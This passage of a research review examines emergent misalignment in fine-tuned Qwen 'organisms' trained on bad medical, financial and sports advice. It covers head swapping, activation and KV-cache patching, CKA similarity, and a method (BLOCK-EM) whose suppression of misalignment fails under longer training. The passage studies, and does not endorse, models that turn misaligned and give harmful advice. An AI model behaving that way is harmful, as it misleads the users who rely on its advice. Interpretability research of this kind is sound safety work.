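Organisms can agree on which heads changed without those heads doing the same thing, and Li and Subramani showed how common that might be when they found similar sets of components behind unrelated tasks. Haseeb and Tahir tested for it by moving the three shared heads' outputs from one organism, the donor, into another, the target. If $S$ is the preference for the misaligned answer, the recovered share of the heads' effect is

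$$\frac{S_{\text{donor's heads}} - S_{\text{base's heads}}}{S_{\text{target's own heads}} - S_{\text{base's heads}}}$$

A value of 0 means the donor's heads do no more than the base model's, and 1 means they work as well as the target's own. The medical organism's heads recovered 0.59 of the effect in the financial organism and 0.83 in the sports one. The other four combinations recovered between 0.98 and 1.19. The two lower values may only mean that medical training changed these heads less, since replacing them with the base model's had the smallest effect in the medical organism.

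This result is better evidence of shared function than the overlap is. Copying a vector from one model into another only works if both use the same coordinates, at least for the relevant directions. Swapping heads is therefore a stricter test than CKA between displacements, because CKA is unaffected by rotations.

The missing control is again a harmless donor. If the harmless medical model's three heads also recovered half of the effect in the financial organism, much of the recovery would come from something that advice training does in general, such as making answers shorter or more confident. The near-zero effect of replacing heads in the harmless model makes this less likely, but that test used the medical top five, different prompts and a different target. A donor from a harmful fine-tune with another seed would also help show how much recovery to expect from a near-copy of the target.

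Fixed answers let every model process the same text, but in Nadaf's experiment the log-probability of fixed misaligned answers rose almost as much after harmless training. Haseeb and Tahir's preference score is less vulnerable to this problem because it subtracts the log-probability of an aligned answer. They didn't repeat the swap with freely written answers, so we don't know whether a financial organism with the sports organism's heads would give bad advice as often as it did before the swap.

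### Do the heads that change most matter most?

An informal experiment from 2026, which its author describes as exploratory, looked for parts of a medical organism that would make it safe again if their activations were copied from the base model. It used a published organism made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, divided into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP layers. The search first tested copying for each of the 200 units whose weights the adapter had changed most. It then built up a set one unit at a time, keeping a unit if it made the organism choose safer answers to multiple-choice medical questions without worsening its answers to science questions too much.

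The search stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. With these heads copied from the base, the organism gave safe written answers to 27 of 36 new medical questions, compared with 3 before and 30 for the base. On the multiple-choice medical questions, copying the selected heads shifted the score towards the safe answer by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for a random set of 17 units. However, it also shifted the score on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random set. The search therefore seems to have found heads that strongly influence multiple-choice answers of any kind, some of which also matter for medical safety. The written-answer test did not include the random set, and all the results come from one seed.

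The most relevant result for similarity scores is a rank correlation of −0.167 between how much the adapter changed a unit's weights and how much copying that unit changed the organism's behaviour. If anything, the units that changed most affected behaviour slightly less. This number may not be reliable, because the search tested only the 200 most changed units one by one, and leaving out the rest of the range tends to weaken a correlation. It is also unclear how 17 heads passed a first filter based on weight change, since the adapter changed only MLP weights, according to the write-up. If so, the heads' own weights were identical to the base's, and their outputs changed only because their inputs did.

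Still, the result agrees with *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, whose larger comparison also found that change is a poor guide to importance. CKA measures activations instead of weights, so it would register a head whose output changed because of earlier layers. But a ranking by CKA could still miss important heads, because centring removes any vector that a head adds identically on every prompt. If such a vector pushed the model strongly towards misaligned answers, Haseeb and Tahir's patching would rank the head near the top.

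Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, suggest that, for some behaviours, LoRA fine-tuning acts like learned steering, which activates something the base model can already do. Emergent misalignment may well work this way. If so, a large average displacement would be a better first indication that a head is important than a low CKA.

Checking this takes little compute. For each of the 368 heads, a researcher could calculate debiased CKA with the base, the mean of the head's displacement, and the varying part of that displacement, then correlate all three with the patching scores. The comparison should be within layers, because both patching effects and similarity change with depth. Until someone does this, the heads with the lowest CKA are at best candidates for patching.

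### What patching adds to similarity, and what it leaves open

A similarity score compares two models as they are. Patching makes a third model out of them and shows how it behaves, so it can detect whether a difference has consequences. The direction of the patch determines what the test can support:

- Copying from the organism into the base tests whether the copied part is sufficient for the behaviour.
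- Copying from the base into the organism tests whether the organism relies on that part.

A part can be sufficient for misalignment without the organism relying on it. For example, if two groups of heads can each produce misalignment on their own, the organism doesn't rely on either one. Haseeb and Tahir's experiment with written answers tests only reliance. When they patched activations into the base, they measured a cosine at layer 23, but not whether the base began to give bad advice.

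Loos and Eberle tested both by patching a larger part of the model, the KV cache, which holds the keys and values computed for earlier tokens that later tokens attend to. They trained three base models on 12 tasks each, using Turner and colleagues' recipe. The tasks included the three kinds of bad advice, harmless habits such as always answering in German, and skills such as extracting records in a fixed format.

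The base Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time when the whole cache was copied into it from a medical organism. The organism itself gave them 7.2% of the time, and the base alone gave none. Copying the base's cache into the organisms mostly removed their misalignment. The organisms' cache is therefore largely sufficient to produce the misalignment, and their own misalignment depends on it.

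Among the harmless tasks, answering in German also transferred to the base with the cache and mostly disappeared from the fine-tune without it, while extracting records mostly did not transfer. The causal pattern in the misaligned organisms is therefore not specific to harmful behavior. Had the study covered only the three bad-advice organisms, readers could easily have taken their agreement as evidence of a shared mechanism for misalignment.

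The experiment also bears on which tokens to compare. When Loos and Eberle extended the patch token by token, they found that most of the effect came from a few positions in the system prompt and chat template, and that the last prompt token mattered especially for misalignment. These tokens were the same in every training example, so a harmless control that uses a different template could differ from the organisms at these positions, whatever its data. The last prompt token, where Haseeb and Tahir measured their effect, seems a sensible place to compare heads, but any fine-tune with this template is likely to cause changes there too.

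Further training may replace even a part that the organism relies on. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified a fixed set of internal features that control misalignment and penalised any strengthening of them during fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six training domains, which is good evidence that the domains use some of the same features. But under prolonged fine-tuning the misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers. Three organisms might therefore have heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 in common because changing those heads is the easiest way to produce misalignment within a few hundred updates, and longer training might produce it another way.

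The most informative next step for the three shared heads is to rank all 368 heads in harmless models, which requires no new harmful ones. Haseeb and Tahir could use their harmless medical model and train two more on financial and sports advice, each with its own seed. If heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18 also rank at the top in all three models, the overlap reflects how Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct adapts to advice data. If they rank far down, the case for a shared misalignment mechanism becomes much stronger, although the p-value still can't fall below 0.05 with three harmful and three harmless models.
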